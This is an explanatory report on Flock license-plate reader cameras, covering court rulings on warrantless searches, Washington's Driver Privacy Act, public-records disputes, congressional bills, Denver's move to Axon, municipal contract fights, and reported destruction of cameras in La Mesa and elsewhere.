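*Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) describes the case of Melisa Kyle, whom a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy saw change lanes without signaling in May 2026. Her car had a California plate, so the deputy searched Flock's national database, which returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. He questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

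Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs from evidence on October 1. She ruled that the Flock search was unconstitutional without a warrant and called it "indiscriminate mass surveillance". She answered the argument that cars travel in plain view by saying that phones do too. Hill accepted that the cameras reveal less than a phone, but she objected that police could passively record people's whereabouts over a long period and use the information for any purpose.

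Kyle's record contained fewer sightings than either Norfolk plaintiff's. Schmidt's 475 sightings come to more than 100 a month, about twice as many as Hill found troubling, so the number of records alone doesn't explain why the two judges disagree. Hill considered an actual search, which a deputy ran with little reason for suspicion and which tracked a driver across state lines. Police had never looked up either of the plaintiffs before Davis, and he considered only one city's cameras.

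Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley that this was the first time a court had required a warrant for some plate-reader searches. That may be true of federal courts, but the Norfolk circuit judge had ruled much the same way in 2024.

Most judges have sided with police. Davis cited a September 2025 federal ruling in New York, which found that "nearly every court" to consider the question had allowed warrantless searches of plate databases. Federal judges in Illinois, Kansas and Ohio rejected challenges to plate readers that year, although the Ohio judge expressed "serious doubt" about where the limit lies. Flock expects an appeals court to overturn Hill's decision.

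In November another federal judge, Bill Lewis of Alabama, rejected her reasoning and refused to exclude Flock evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, according to Sanders (2026) in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. Lewis wrote that the database provides a "snapshot" of a car at one moment, and that he could not speculate about what Flock might be able to do later. Neither decision binds the Fourth Circuit. A man whom police had connected to five armed robberies in North Texas also appealed on similar grounds in October, according to the television reporter Amelia Jones (2026) in *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*.

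### What would change the result

Under Davis's approach, the result depends mainly on how complete the record is. He noted that if a city put a camera at one street corner after another, the case might resemble the GPS tracking in *Jones*. Norfolk is still far from that, but police officials have repeatedly said they want more cameras. The department also plans to install 65 video cameras in roughly the same places as the plate readers, and 34 of them were working by April. Davis considered only the plate readers, with the features Norfolk was using.

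It also matters who is suing. A driver whose month of movements an officer had looked up could challenge that search, as Kyle did, and could ask for much less than the plaintiffs do. Under a rule like Hill's, police could keep the cameras and get a warrant before looking through a suspect's history. If police instead needed a warrant to record drivers at all, they could not comply by getting warrants, because no judge could find probable cause for every car in Norfolk. If the Fourth Circuit accepted the plaintiffs' whole argument, the city would probably have to switch the system off or redesign it to stop keeping records of everyone.

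The appeal was still pending in late November 2026. Opponents also held a rally in October to urge the city to cancel its contract, according to WHRO's *Anti-Flock camera group rallies to push Norfolk to cancel contract* (2026).

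## Stanwood, Washington: public records and new legislation

In April 2025 Jose Rodriguez, who lives in Oregon, asked the city of Stanwood, Washington, for every picture its Flock cameras had taken between 5 and 6 p.m. on March 30. Stanwood, a city of about 8,000 people north of Seattle, had 14 cameras, which had been running for about four months. The police had not used the pictures in any investigation, and nobody was sure whether the state's Public Records Act covered them. In May the city switched the cameras off until a court could decide.

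The Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025) reports that the council approved the $92,000 contract in November 2024. Councilmember Schmitt cast the only vote against it. He later told The Herald that at the time he had doubts about the records law and thought the price was too high.

Rodriguez had sent a similar request to nearby Sedro-Woolley. That summer the two cities asked the Skagit County Superior Court to rule that the pictures were not public records, or were at least exempt from disclosure. Stanwood's city attorney also wrote to a state senator in July asking for a law exempting plate-reader data. Washington already had an exemption for red-light cameras.

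On November 6, 2025, Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski ruled against the cities, and they appealed. While the appeal was pending, the legislature passed Senate Bill 6002, the Driver Privacy Act, which exempts the pictures from records requests and limits how agencies can use plate readers. The House approved it 84–10 on March 5, 2026, and the Senate 39–10 on March 10. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 30, and it took effect immediately. Two days later, according to The Herald's *Stanwood to reactivate Flock Safety cameras in light of new law* (2026), Stanwood announced that it would switch its cameras back on in early April, once staff had checked that the locations complied with the law.

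The cameras had been off for about six months when Neidzwski ruled. A summary in *Articles & Evidence*, a list of news reports on the campaign website Stop Flock, wrongly puts the ruling before the shutdown.

### Why the pictures were public

The cities argued that a picture on Flock's cloud servers becomes a public record only when an officer downloads it. They would have had to run a new search to answer Rodriguez's request, which they considered creating a new record.

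Neidzwski disagreed, because the cities had the pictures taken for police work. "Otherwise, the cities would not be paying to have it," she said of the system. EFF welcomed the ruling because it protects public access even when a private company stores the data. Under the opposite rule, an agency could keep almost any record secret by storing it with a contractor.

The cities also relied on an exemption for police intelligence. Neidzwski accepted that the pictures had "serious privacy implications", but the exemption covers specific intelligence information, and these pictures were unrelated to any case. The exemption might have covered pictures that police had gathered about one suspect. It did not keep these pictures from the public because the cameras photographed everyone who drove past, which is the feature that most worries privacy advocates.

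Other judges in the state were divided. A Pierce County judge ruled in December that Flock records were not public, while Judge Joseph Wilson of Snohomish County sided with Rodriguez in February 2026 in a case involving the city of Everett. Everett's lawyer had warned that a stalker could use the pictures to learn a target's routine. Wilson responded by asking whether the city "gets to invade everybody's privacy" while nobody else can see the results, according to The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record*.

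### Pictures and search logs

Spokane County Sheriff John Nowels pointed out that he could in theory file a public records request for every scan of his ex's license plate from the past month, according to InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers* (2026). A stalker could use such a request to get the data without the police login that officers in Columbus and elsewhere needed.

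Outsiders have often caught misuse that police departments missed, which is the main argument for open records. In Mountain View, and in most of the stalking cases that outsiders uncovered, they used search logs, not pictures of other drivers. Keeping the logs public and the pictures private would therefore preserve most of the oversight while protecting drivers from most of the risk.

Washington's law roughly does this. *Closing the Blinds* (2026), from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, explains that the exemption covers what the cameras collect but not the logs of who used the system. The law may make these logs easier to get in some cities, because agencies must now obtain them from their vendor and keep them for two years. Everett and Arlington had refused to give The Herald their logs because the cities had never opened them, although five other cities released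 theirs.

The compromise still makes it harder for people to find searches for their own plates. Before releasing a log, an agency must partly black out any plate numbers, and the law doesn't specify how much. Marci Bakely, the Georgia woman who found about 600 searches by looking up her own plate, might see only a few characters of it in a Washington log. She would probably notice hundreds of searches for a plate that resembled hers, but she could easily miss them if there were only ten.

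Drivers can't use a records request to get scans of their own cars either. An exception for owners would help people learn how much the cameras reveal about them, but it would also let a husband track his wife if the car she drives is registered in his name. Researchers can get data only with identifying information removed. That probably rules out an independent test of how often the software misreads plates, because the testers would need to see the plates.

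It was also unclear whether the exemption applied to requests already filed. Sarah Doar, the lawyer who wrote MRSC's analysis, thought it did. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that filing a request does not guarantee a right to the records. In her view, an agency should apply the law in force on the day it would release them. A Skagit County judge nevertheless ordered Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley to fulfill the earlier request, according to Stop Flock's *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*.

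The order may have had little practical effect because the requested pictures had been automatically deleted after 30 days, according to a 404 Media report quoted in beSpacific's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records*. In June 2026 the two cities asked the appeals court to dismiss their appeal because of the new law. Everett, which had preserved its pictures, paid $25,000 to settle with Rodriguez, according to The Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026).

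### What Washington's law allows and forbids

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) bans state and local agencies from using plate readers except for listed purposes. Police may compare scans with hotlists and search for vehicles that are stolen, linked to a missing or endangered person, involved in a felony or gross misdemeanor, or registered to someone wanted on a warrant for such a crime. They can't use the cameras to investigate crimes less serious than a gross misdemeanor, which can bring up to 364 days in jail. Other agencies may use plate readers for parking enforcement, traffic studies and checks on commercial trucks.

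The law forbids using the readers to enforce immigration law, investigate reproductive or gender-affirming care that the state protects, or monitor activity protected by the First Amendment, such as protests. Agencies also may not collect data at or immediately around schools, places of worship, courts, food banks, and facilities that provide protected health care or handle immigration matters.

A city can comply with the location rule by moving a fixed camera, but the rule is harder to follow with readers mounted on patrol cars. Renton, near Seattle, switched off its car-mounted readers when the law took effect. Councilmember James Alberson complained that officers would have to turn them off and on every time they passed a protected place, according to Kent Reporter's *Renton City Council*. His colleague Carmen Rivera replied that this showed officers could comply.

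Agencies must delete most scans within 21 days, though police can keep a scan for as long as they need it as evidence. Police also need a warrant to get plate data from private owners. Elsewhere, a homeowner association can opt in to sharing its data with police.

Several rules address failures like those in Mountain View. Vendors must keep sharing off by default, include controls that block unauthorized agencies, and not change an agency's sharing permissions without its knowledge or consent. An employee could still turn on a sharing setting by mistake, but the vendor's controls should stop the data from reaching federal immigration officers directly.

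The rules on sharing within Washington are less clear. One clause forbids agencies to disclose plate data except in court proceedings, but the next lets them give other authorized state and local agencies direct access to their systems. The ACLU of Washington evidently thinks such sharing remains legal, since it criticized the law for not banning it. So a police department on the other side of the state can probably still search Stanwood's cameras.

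An alert alone no longer justifies a traffic stop. Unless officers have another reason for suspicion, they must check that the plate on the car matches the camera's picture, then separately confirm that the number is in a police database. The first check would not have helped Joel Feder in Plymouth, because the picture did show his plate. The second might have, if an officer had entered all seven characters. Neither check would catch a plate that someone had added to the database by mistake.

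### Audits and penalties

The log of each search must include the user, the time, the purpose, either a case number or the number of a call for service, and, in a criminal investigation, the type of offense. Privacy advocates had wanted a similar case-number requirement. The purpose alone would be a weak check. The ACLU reports that officers got past one of Flock's earlier filters by typing "hehehe" as the reason, and that a later menu gave them acceptable reasons to choose from.

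Each agency must audit its own searches at least once a year. Agencies had until September 26, 2026, to register their systems with the state attorney general. By December 2027 they must begin publishing annual reports that list their camera locations and the number of scans, alerts, arrests and recovered cars. These reports should give a better picture of results than Flock's survey of its customers.

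Deliberately searching for an unauthorized purpose is now a gross misdemeanor in Washington. In neighboring Idaho, a sheriff who repeatedly looked up his wife's car was not charged, partly because the state had no such offense. *Sunnyside officer charged, resigns after allegedly using Flock cameras to stalk woman* (Dallas, 2026) reported a Washington case in November. For searches made since March 30, prosecutors only have to prove that an officer deliberately used the system for a purpose the law doesn't allow, not that the officer stalked someone.

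People harmed by a violation can sue for damages, and courts must generally exclude evidence obtained by knowingly breaking the rules on use. The state's consumer protection law also applies to vendors that break the rules.

Flock Safety's *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington* (2026) calls the law one of the strictest in the country and lists technology vendors among the groups that helped shape it. Tee Sannon of the ACLU of Washington called the law "a floor, not a ceiling" and wanted shorter data retention and a ban on using the cameras for gross misdemeanors.

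In response to the new law, Everett restarted its cameras on April 7, while Spokane and Pierce counties shut theirs down, according to MyNorthwest's *Stanwood reactivates Flock cameras*. Lynnwood's mayor had wanted to wait for the bill, but the city canceled its contract in February because many councilmembers distrusted Flock regardless of what the law required. By August, some Washington police agencies were adding cameras to make up for a shortage of officers, according to Guzman (2026) in *Washington law enforcement expands Flock camera use amid concerns*.

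### How other states compare

At least 23 other states had regulated plate readers by the time Washington did, according to Government Technology (2026). Their retention limits vary widely. New Hampshire's is three minutes, except for hotlist matches, and Georgia's is 30 months, according to a presentation posted by the New Mexico Legislature.

Under New Hampshire's limit, police can still catch a stolen car as it passes a camera, but they can search almost no past scans. They could not have traced the Brown University gunman's car through two weeks of scans under that limit. Georgia's limit is more than 40 times as long as Washington's.

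| | Washington (2026) | Virginia (2025) | Georgia (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 21 days | 21 days | 30 months |
| Sharing | State and local agencies in Washington | Police agencies in Virginia | Other law enforcement agencies |
| Permitted police uses | Felonies, gross misdemeanors, stolen cars, wanted or missing people | Criminal investigations, stolen cars, wanted or missing people, human trafficking | Any law enforcement purpose |
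| Audits | Internal, at least yearly | Internal, at least every 30 days | None required |
| Penalties for misuse | Gross misdemeanor; injured people can sue | Misdemeanor | Aggravated misdemeanor |

Virginia's experience shows the risk of relying on departments to police themselves. Its law looks about as strict as Washington's and requires more frequent audits. Yet a state commission found that 21% of agencies had kept data too long, 30 had illegally shared it with federal or out-of-state agencies, and 26 had no policy on plate readers, according to Stop Flock's summary of a March 2026 radio report. Washington's registration requirement should at least expose agencies without a policy, because the head of each agency must certify that the agency has one.

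New Mexico requires yearly audits that list the number and purpose of searches, the outside agencies with access, and any unauthorized uses. The presentation to its legislature also called for a retention limit and meaningful penalties. In Pennsylvania, a bipartisan group announced in August 2026 that it would propose civil penalties and a right to sue, Stateline reported.

### Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate's crime and counterterrorism subcommittee, opened an investigation of Flock on August 26, 2026. He demanded that Langley explain how the company protects Americans' data, according to his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026). Langley declined to testify at the subcommittee's September 23 hearing, according to the office's *Press Releases*.

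Senators from both parties said at the hearing that the network could violate constitutional privacy rights, according to News From The States' *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say* (2026). Lindsey Isaacs, the Florida driver who had spent 13 days in jail over a crash, cried through much of the hearing. Hawley argued that the number of cameras mattered less than the fact that they were "all linked together, empowered and searchable by AI".

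A week later he introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act. Smalley reports that it would require written approval before an officer searches the data, regular audits by supervisors, and encryption of the data. It would also ban facial recognition on the cameras and limit retention to 10 days, which is shorter than Washington's limit but longer than the seven days Flock now recommends.

Like Washington's law, Hawley's bill would shield drivers' data from records requests. If that included search logs, outsiders would lose the main way they have discovered misuse. The bill would also bar vendors from accessing the data, which would be hard for Flock to comply with because it runs the system on its own cloud servers. The bill's ban on sharing covers nongovernmental third parties, so it would do little to prevent the police searches that angered Mountain View.

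On October 2, Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the Ban Flock Act. It would prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers and, according to Scripps News' *New bill would bar federal government use of Flock cameras* (2026), from getting the data the readers collect. Despite the bill's title, cities could keep Flock cameras they pay for themselves, and presumably businesses and homeowner associations could too.

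But cities that did so could lose federal money. According to *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the bill would block federal funding for state and local governments that use the technology. If that means all federal funding, few cities could afford to keep their cameras, and the bill would come close to a ban in practice. If it means only grants for the cameras, locally funded programs could continue almost unaffected. The bill would also let people sue the federal government for violating their rights with plate readers, but this wouldn't help someone like Feder, whom city police stopped.

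Republican Representatives Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison have proposed a similar use of federal funding. Their Flock-Off Act would ban federal spending on plate readers. State and local governments would have 180 days to stop using readers bought with federal money, or lose further funding under the relevant program, according to the Office of Rep. Burlison's *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce Legislation*.

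Chad Marlow of the ACLU called the bills from both parties "a very good sign" but told Smalley that only a ban would fully protect people. Police departments that support the cameras mainly argue that they have too few officers to do the same work without them. Stanwood's spokesperson called the cameras a "force multiplier" for a small city. Requiring written approval could also delay urgent searches unless the rule exempted emergencies. But Smalley notes that some officers and prosecutors have questioned whether Flock searches are constitutional.

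Neither Hawley's bill nor the Ban Flock Act had become law by early December. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

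## Denver, Colorado: how a city ends a contract and what replaces it

On May 5, 2025, the Denver City Council voted 12–0 against extending the city's contract with Flock. The company's cameras stayed up until March 31, 2026, the day the council voted 7–6 to replace them with plate readers from Axon, a company best known for Tasers and police body cameras.

Denver first signed with Flock in March 2023. Willard's *Denver kills camera contract over ICE fears* puts the cost of the original contract at $339,450 and of the proposed two-year extension at $666,000. By then the city had 111 cameras at 70 intersections, and residents worried that immigration authorities could search the camera data.

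Mayor Mike Johnston's office had asked the council to vote the extension down, according to Denver7, so the unanimous vote was less of a defeat for him than it looks. Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025) reported that he planned to keep the cameras running as a pilot while a task force gathered public feedback.

That summer the mayor's office signed a new contract for just under $500,000, the amount at which a Denver contract needs council approval. In October it announced a five-month extension at no cost, which also avoided a vote. "I'm tired of seeing major public safety decisions made behind council's back," Councilmember Flor Alvidrez said in Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City’s Use of Flock License Plate Readers*.

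Johnston got stricter terms with the free extension. Flock agreed to pay $100,000 each time Denver's data was shared with a federal agency, and to allow searches only for certain crimes. Outside police departments that wanted access had to promise not to pass data to the federal government for immigration enforcement.

Nine of the 13 council members still asked the city auditor, Timothy O'Brien, not to sign the extension. In CBS News' *Denver City Council seeks to block Flock cameras contract*, O'Brien says he will consider whether the city had "intentionally split" the contract to get around the council. When he refused to sign in February 2026, he gave a different reason, saying that 80% of those with access to Denver's Flock data were outside the city's public safety department and that the city could be liable if they misused it.

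The cameras kept running after O'Brien refused to sign the contract. According to CBS News' *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*, the mayor's office said the contract took effect when Johnston signed it and that O'Brien had no lawful basis for withholding his signature. Have I Been Flocked argued that Flock appeared to be running the cameras without an active contract. If so, Denver might have had trouble collecting the $100,000 penalty, and the missing signature could have weakened the protections critics wanted.

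On February 24, days after the auditor's refusal, Johnston announced that Denver would let the Flock contract expire and switch to Axon. "We've heard the community loud and clear," he said, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026). Flock's spokesman said the company was proud of its work with Denver's police and hoped to work with the city again.

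### Spending limits

Many local governments let a mayor, sheriff or department head approve small purchases without a council vote. This saves councils time, but it also lets officials keep a controversial program going through a series of small or free agreements.

Axon's one-year contract cost only $150,000, so Johnston could also have signed it without a council vote. He asked for one because he had told members in October that he would bring them a long-term agreement, according to Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* (2026).

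The sheriff's office in Knox County, Tennessee, bought Flock cameras in repeated purchases just under the $25,000 threshold for county review. According to Govly's (2026) summary of a special meeting on August 24, the county's 2020 contract with Flock had expired and commissioners could not find a valid agreement replacing it.

Farragut Press' *ALPR cameras being taken down after unanimous vote* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office had paid Flock a total of $274,720. If each payment was below $25,000, there were at least 11. Glenn Jacobs, then the county's mayor, wrote to Flock on August 12 to question the deal because the total was well above the amount that needed county approval.

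The dispute began when the sheriff's office planned to use state grant money to add 270 cameras to the county's existing 143 or so. On August 31 the commission voted 11–0 to have the cameras removed within 30 days. WPLN, a public radio station, reported that the ordinance also bans new agreements with companies that supply them.

The ordinance didn't cancel whatever contract existed, so some commissioners worried that the county might still owe Flock money. Commissioner Larsen Jay, who backed the ordinance, said he didn't mind "cutting checks back". The county could argue that it owes nothing under an agreement that was never properly approved, though Flock could reply that the sheriff's office ordered and used the cameras.

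A simple remedy would be to count everything an agency pays one supplier over several years toward the limit. That would have brought the Knox County purchases to the commission much sooner. It would not have applied to Denver's extension, which was free, so the city would also need a rule requiring a vote on any extension of a surveillance contract.

### Automatic renewal

Troy, a city in upstate New York, leased 26 Flock cameras for $78,000 a year under a contract that ran until March 31, 2026. *City of Troy officials and residents engaged in heated debate over Flock* (Simmons, 2026) quotes a clause that renews the contract for at least another year unless one side gives notice 30 days before it ends, so Troy's deadline was March 1.

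The council met to discuss the contract on March 19. More than 100 residents spoke against the cameras, and after six hours the council put off a decision. Members said they had received the legislation only after the deadline for leaving the contract had passed. The contract then renewed.

WAMC (2026), the local public radio station, reported that Mayor Carmella Mantello blamed the council for delaying instead of voting not to renew. But a vote against renewal on March 19 would have missed the notice deadline by 18 days, so it would have worked only if Flock had waived the deadline. Flock may have been willing to do so, since the city said the company was "on standby" while the council considered the contract. Flock's spokesperson wouldn't discuss the terms.

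The all-Democratic council then told the city auditor not to pay. Mantello, a Republican, responded by declaring a public safety emergency to keep the cameras. She warned that Flock could hold the city liable for the money even if the company removed the cameras, according to *Troy mayor declares public safety emergency amid Flock camera debate* (Shrestha, 2026).

The city charter lets the mayor "summon, deputize, and employ such other persons deemed necessary" in an emergency. This seems meant for hiring extra help during a flood or a riot. Council President Sue Steele said the conditions for an emergency did not exist. The council sued to overturn the order, according to the American Immigration Council's *Troy, NY City Council Moves to Defund Flock License Plate Readers* (2026), and a member introduced a local law to regulate the cameras. In May, Mantello announced her own limits on how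 Flock collects and shares the city's data, according to WAMC (2026).

Mantello was reasonably concerned about liability, because refusing to pay a bill doesn't end a contract. The council had good grounds to argue that it never got a real chance to decide. The city could have avoided both problems by putting the March 1 deadline on the council's calendar in January, when five new members took office.

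### Leaving early

A city that ends a contract before it expires may have to pay for the remaining years. In Newburgh, New York, the police chief told the council in June 2026 that canceling would cost more than $400,000, according to WAMC's *Residents call on Newburgh City Council to end city’s contract with Flock* (2026). The city had bought its plate readers with a state grant.

Councilmember Ronald Zorilla said he didn't want to live in a surveillance state but would hate to lose that money. A vote to cancel failed in August after councilmembers argued over whether the resolution went far enough, according to WAMC's *Newburgh City Council can't get Flock ban over the line* (2026).

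Denver avoided this problem by waiting for its contract to expire, but the cameras kept recording in the meantime. A short contract makes leaving cheaper. A clause that lets the city cancel without giving a reason would also help, as long as it doesn't require the city to pay for the unused years.

### Taking the cameras down

Because Flock owns the cameras, a city that ends a contract usually depends on the company to collect them. The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026) reported that city officials confirmed Denver's cameras came down on the last day of the contract.

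Removals have gone less smoothly elsewhere. Verona, Wisconsin, and later Columbus put bags over their cameras. In Grass Valley, California, and Dayton, Minnesota, cameras reappeared after they were removed, and Plymouth found a contractor replacing one that its police had unplugged. In St. Lucie County, Florida, some cameras turned out to have no permits.

When Langley met Denver Councilmember Sarah Parady in July 2025, he gave one reason cameras can stay up after a contract ends. According to notes of the meeting published by Have I Been Flocked, he didn't know when Denver had last paid. He said that cities were often slow to pay and that Flock would leave cameras up without recent payment if it sensed that the city still wanted them.

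This is sensible when a customer's paperwork is late, but it works badly when a city's leaders disagree, because Flock then has to guess who speaks for the city. In Denver that July, the mayor wanted the cameras, but the council had unanimously rejected the extension.

Knox County set clearer terms: the sheriff's office had until September 16 to remove the cameras, and county staff would take them down if it didn't. A contract could include a similar deadline and require Flock to switch the cameras off remotely on the last day and confirm it in writing.

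### Who keeps the data

Removing a camera doesn't delete the pictures it has taken. Denver's police planned to keep Flock records they needed for active investigations and let the rest expire after the usual 30 days. Knox County's commissioners ordered everything destroyed except records connected to active investigations.

The retention clause matters most. The Los Angeles police inspector general found one that lasts five years. If a similar clause remained in force after a contract ended, Flock could keep a picture taken in June 2026 until 2031.

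Los Angeles let its own Flock contract lapse that June. In October the city council delayed a police pilot of Axon plate readers to give officials more time to review the privacy protections, according to *Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The lapse ended the Flock service but did not settle whether the city should use plate readers at all.

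In Berkeley, California, a draft contract reportedly gave Flock a license to keep anonymized data. Such a license can let the company keep data past a retention limit, because the limit may cover only records that identify a car. How much this matters depends on which details Flock removes to anonymize the data.

If Flock deleted the plate numbers but gave each car a code that links its trips, a car that leaves the same quiet street every morning and spends the day at the same office would still point to its driver. A count of cars per hour would reveal almost nothing about anyone. "Anonymized" could describe either kind of data, so a council should ask for a list of the fields the company keeps.

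Berkeley had reason to read the draft closely because a police audit in July 2025 found that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). The agencies used the same statewide lookup feature that had given outside agencies access to Mountain View's camera data.

### Denver's rules for Axon

Denver's new contract changed both the number of cameras and who can search them.

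| | Flock, final terms | Axon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 111 | 50 |
| Retention | 30 days | 21 days |
| Who can search | Denver police, and outside agencies that accept Denver's conditions | Denver police and fire department arson investigators |
| National search | Denver opted out in spring 2025 | Axon doesn't offer one |
| Federal access | $100,000 penalty for each instance | Banned, except by subpoena, warrant or court order |

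Officers must also enter a case number and a reason for each search. Axon can't sell the data, use it to train AI models or run facial recognition on it. Each camera costs $3,000 a year, the same as in the Flock extension that the council rejected.

The police will also hold far less data, because the number of cameras will fall from 111 to 50 and the limit on keeping scans will fall from 30 days to 21. If each camera records about as much traffic as before, the number of stored scans will drop by more than two-thirds. The head of the police cyber bureau told the council that the effect on investigations is unclear. The city credited Flock's cameras with helping to recover more than 400 stolen cars.

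The most important change under the new contract is that officers elsewhere, including ICE agents, can no longer search data from Denver's cameras. The ACLU of Colorado (2026) says that ICE, or police acting for it, searched this data more than 1,400 times between June 2024 and April 2025. The mayor's office had said there were no examples of ICE using information from the cameras. Both statements may be true, because a logged search may have found nothing in Denver.

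Johnston promised that no federal agency could access the data "now or ever", which goes further than the contract. Denverite's *Denver council delays vote on Axon license-plate surveillance amid public debate* (2026) reports that Axon may have to release data under a subpoena, judicial warrant or court order. The company has pledged to fight subpoenas in court, but it could lose. The 21-day limit on keeping scans gives stronger protection because Axon can't hand over scans it has already deleted.

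### The ACLU's objection

The ACLU of Colorado argued that Denver was moving "from one dragnet surveillance company to another" and that, without proper rules, the technology posed the same risks. It wanted the city to regulate data retention, sharing and access before buying more cameras. *Denver Surveillance Task Force Members and Community Organizations Urge "No" Vote* (2026), a letter the ACLU signed, complained that the task force saw the contract only on March 19, less than two weeks before the final vote.

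The letter also raised concerns about Axon. Nine of the 12 members of the company's AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after Axon proposed a drone armed with a Taser. They had warned for years against real-time surveillance, and the cameras Denver was buying can stream live video. Axios' *Denver's proposed license plate reader company has ties to DHS* (2026) reported that Axon also had a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE.

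That contract gives Axon a business reason to stay on good terms with an agency that Denver expects the company to resist in court, though it doesn't give the department access to Denver's cameras. Live video is a more immediate concern, because a limit on stored plate scans doesn't stop an officer from watching a street.

Councilmember Kevin Flynn disagreed that Denver needed an ordinance first, saying the contract had "stronger safeguards and recourse than an ordinance will have". He has a point about the company's duties, because a contract can specify what Axon must do and let the city act if it doesn't.

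But the contract lasts only a year, and a renewal at the same price wouldn't legally need the council's approval, so a future mayor could negotiate weaker rules without a vote. Denver could keep the contract's rules and also pass an ordinance, which would bind the police whichever company supplied the cameras. Changing the ordinance would require public action by the council.

The ACLU understates how much the contract improved the rules on outside access, but it is right that the protections depend too heavily on the mayor. Council President Amanda Sandoval cast the deciding vote for the contract after her colleagues split 6–6, according to the ACLU of Colorado. Mayor Johnston's policy director promised that the city wouldn't add cameras during the first year.

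The Denver Focal's *Denver Councilmembers Push Warrant Requirement for License Plate Surveillance Searches* (2026) reported on December 1 that some council members, whom it didn't name, had since proposed a stronger rule requiring a warrant for each search. A warrant rule, unlike a change of supplier, would address the complaint that Denver's own officers can search a driver's past movements without asking a judge.

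### Switching suppliers or giving up plate readers

Several other cities have turned to Axon. Reno, Nevada, voted 5–2 in October 2026 for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Fresno, California, approved a deal despite residents' objections (Morano, December 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). Cleveland's council was expected to vote on a deal on December 7 (Lewis, 2026, *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*).

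Axon could add features like Flock's during Reno's eight-year agreement, and the city may find it hard to drop only the plate readers because it bought them together with other products. Denver can reconsider after one year, although it also depends on Axon for body cameras and Tasers under a separate five-year, $27 million contract.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that switching vendors makes much difference. *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison with a gambling addict who moves from one betting app to another. The comparison holds for the complaint that the cameras record everyone, but it fits Denver less well because the city also removed more than half the cameras and closed the system to other police departments.

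Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, rejected a similar compromise. Its police proposed replacing 34 Flock cameras with Motorola plate readers at up to 24 locations. The city had asked for suppliers with a record of transparency and public dashboards showing how police used the data, and received six proposals. Police Chief Greg Galliano said the cameras had helped his officers investigate hit-and-runs and burglaries, and that the contract reflected the department's high standards.

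On September 8, 2026, four councilmembers voted against the Motorola contract and the fifth abstained. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Councilmember Robin López asked which of his colleagues had been "subjected to surveillance" or had immigrant relatives. He said another agency using Flock had wrongly run his plate as stolen. John Miki wanted officers to have good tools but voted no because residents didn't trust the companies or believe they could keep others out of the data.

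A contract like Denver's addresses part of Miki's concern by denying other police departments access. It can do little for residents who distrust every supplier, or who object to a record of their movements no matter who holds it. Later that month, Tempe, Arizona, considered banning plate readers from any company, though Buchanan (2026), in *Tempe weighs first-of-its-kind municipal ALPR camera ban*, wrote that the proposal would struggle to pass the city council.

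## La Mesa, California: protest and destroyed cameras

In February 2026, people in La Mesa, a city of about 60,000 just east of San Diego, found two wrecked Flock cameras. Someone had smashed one and left it on the median, and the other was missing key parts. Bill Paul, who runs the local news outlet San Diego Slackers, first reported the damage. In his newsletter, Blood in the Machine, the writer Brian Merchant then began a report on similar incidents around the country with the La Mesa damage.

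Merchant wrote that the damage came weeks after La Mesa had decided to keep its Flock contracts despite public protest. But the meeting Paul described to him took place in San Diego, whose council had voted a month or two earlier to keep its cameras although most attendees wanted them removed. Merchant may have confused the two cities, in which case the vote he described did not concern the cameras that were damaged.

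DeFlock The USA's *La Mesa’s Plate Readers Rack Up Millions of Scans* (2026) reports that the city's plate readers were still logging a scan every few seconds in October. Some of those scans may come from cameras made by Flock's competitor Motorola, since Atlas of Surveillance's *La Mesa Police Department* lists both companies as suppliers.

### What Merchant's report could show

Merchant found reports of people dismantling or smashing Flock cameras in at least five states. IBTimes UK's *ICE Can Reportedly Access Flock Surveillance Cameras* lists at least six destroyed in Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, in 2025, one in Greenview, Illinois, and one in Lisbon, Connecticut. A man in Virginia faced charges over 13 more. Including the two in La Mesa, at least 23 cameras were destroyed, more than half of them allegedly by the man in Virginia, out of the roughly 120,000 that Flock says it has.

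In most cases, the wreckage didn't show why the cameras were destroyed. *Americans are destroying Flock surveillance cameras* (Whittaker, 2026) connected the damage to anger over deportations. That is plausible, but someone left a note on a destroyed pole in Oregon mocking Flock for surveillance in general. Merchant thought someone might have staged the La Mesa wreckage to send a message, though he cited no note or claim of responsibility. A thief who wanted the parts could also have left a camera that way.

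Merchant couldn't establish whether the people responsible were working together either. A group could have planned the similar incidents in distant states, or people could have seen the damage on the news and copied it. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that police in Indiana were still investigating in August whether several incidents there were connected.
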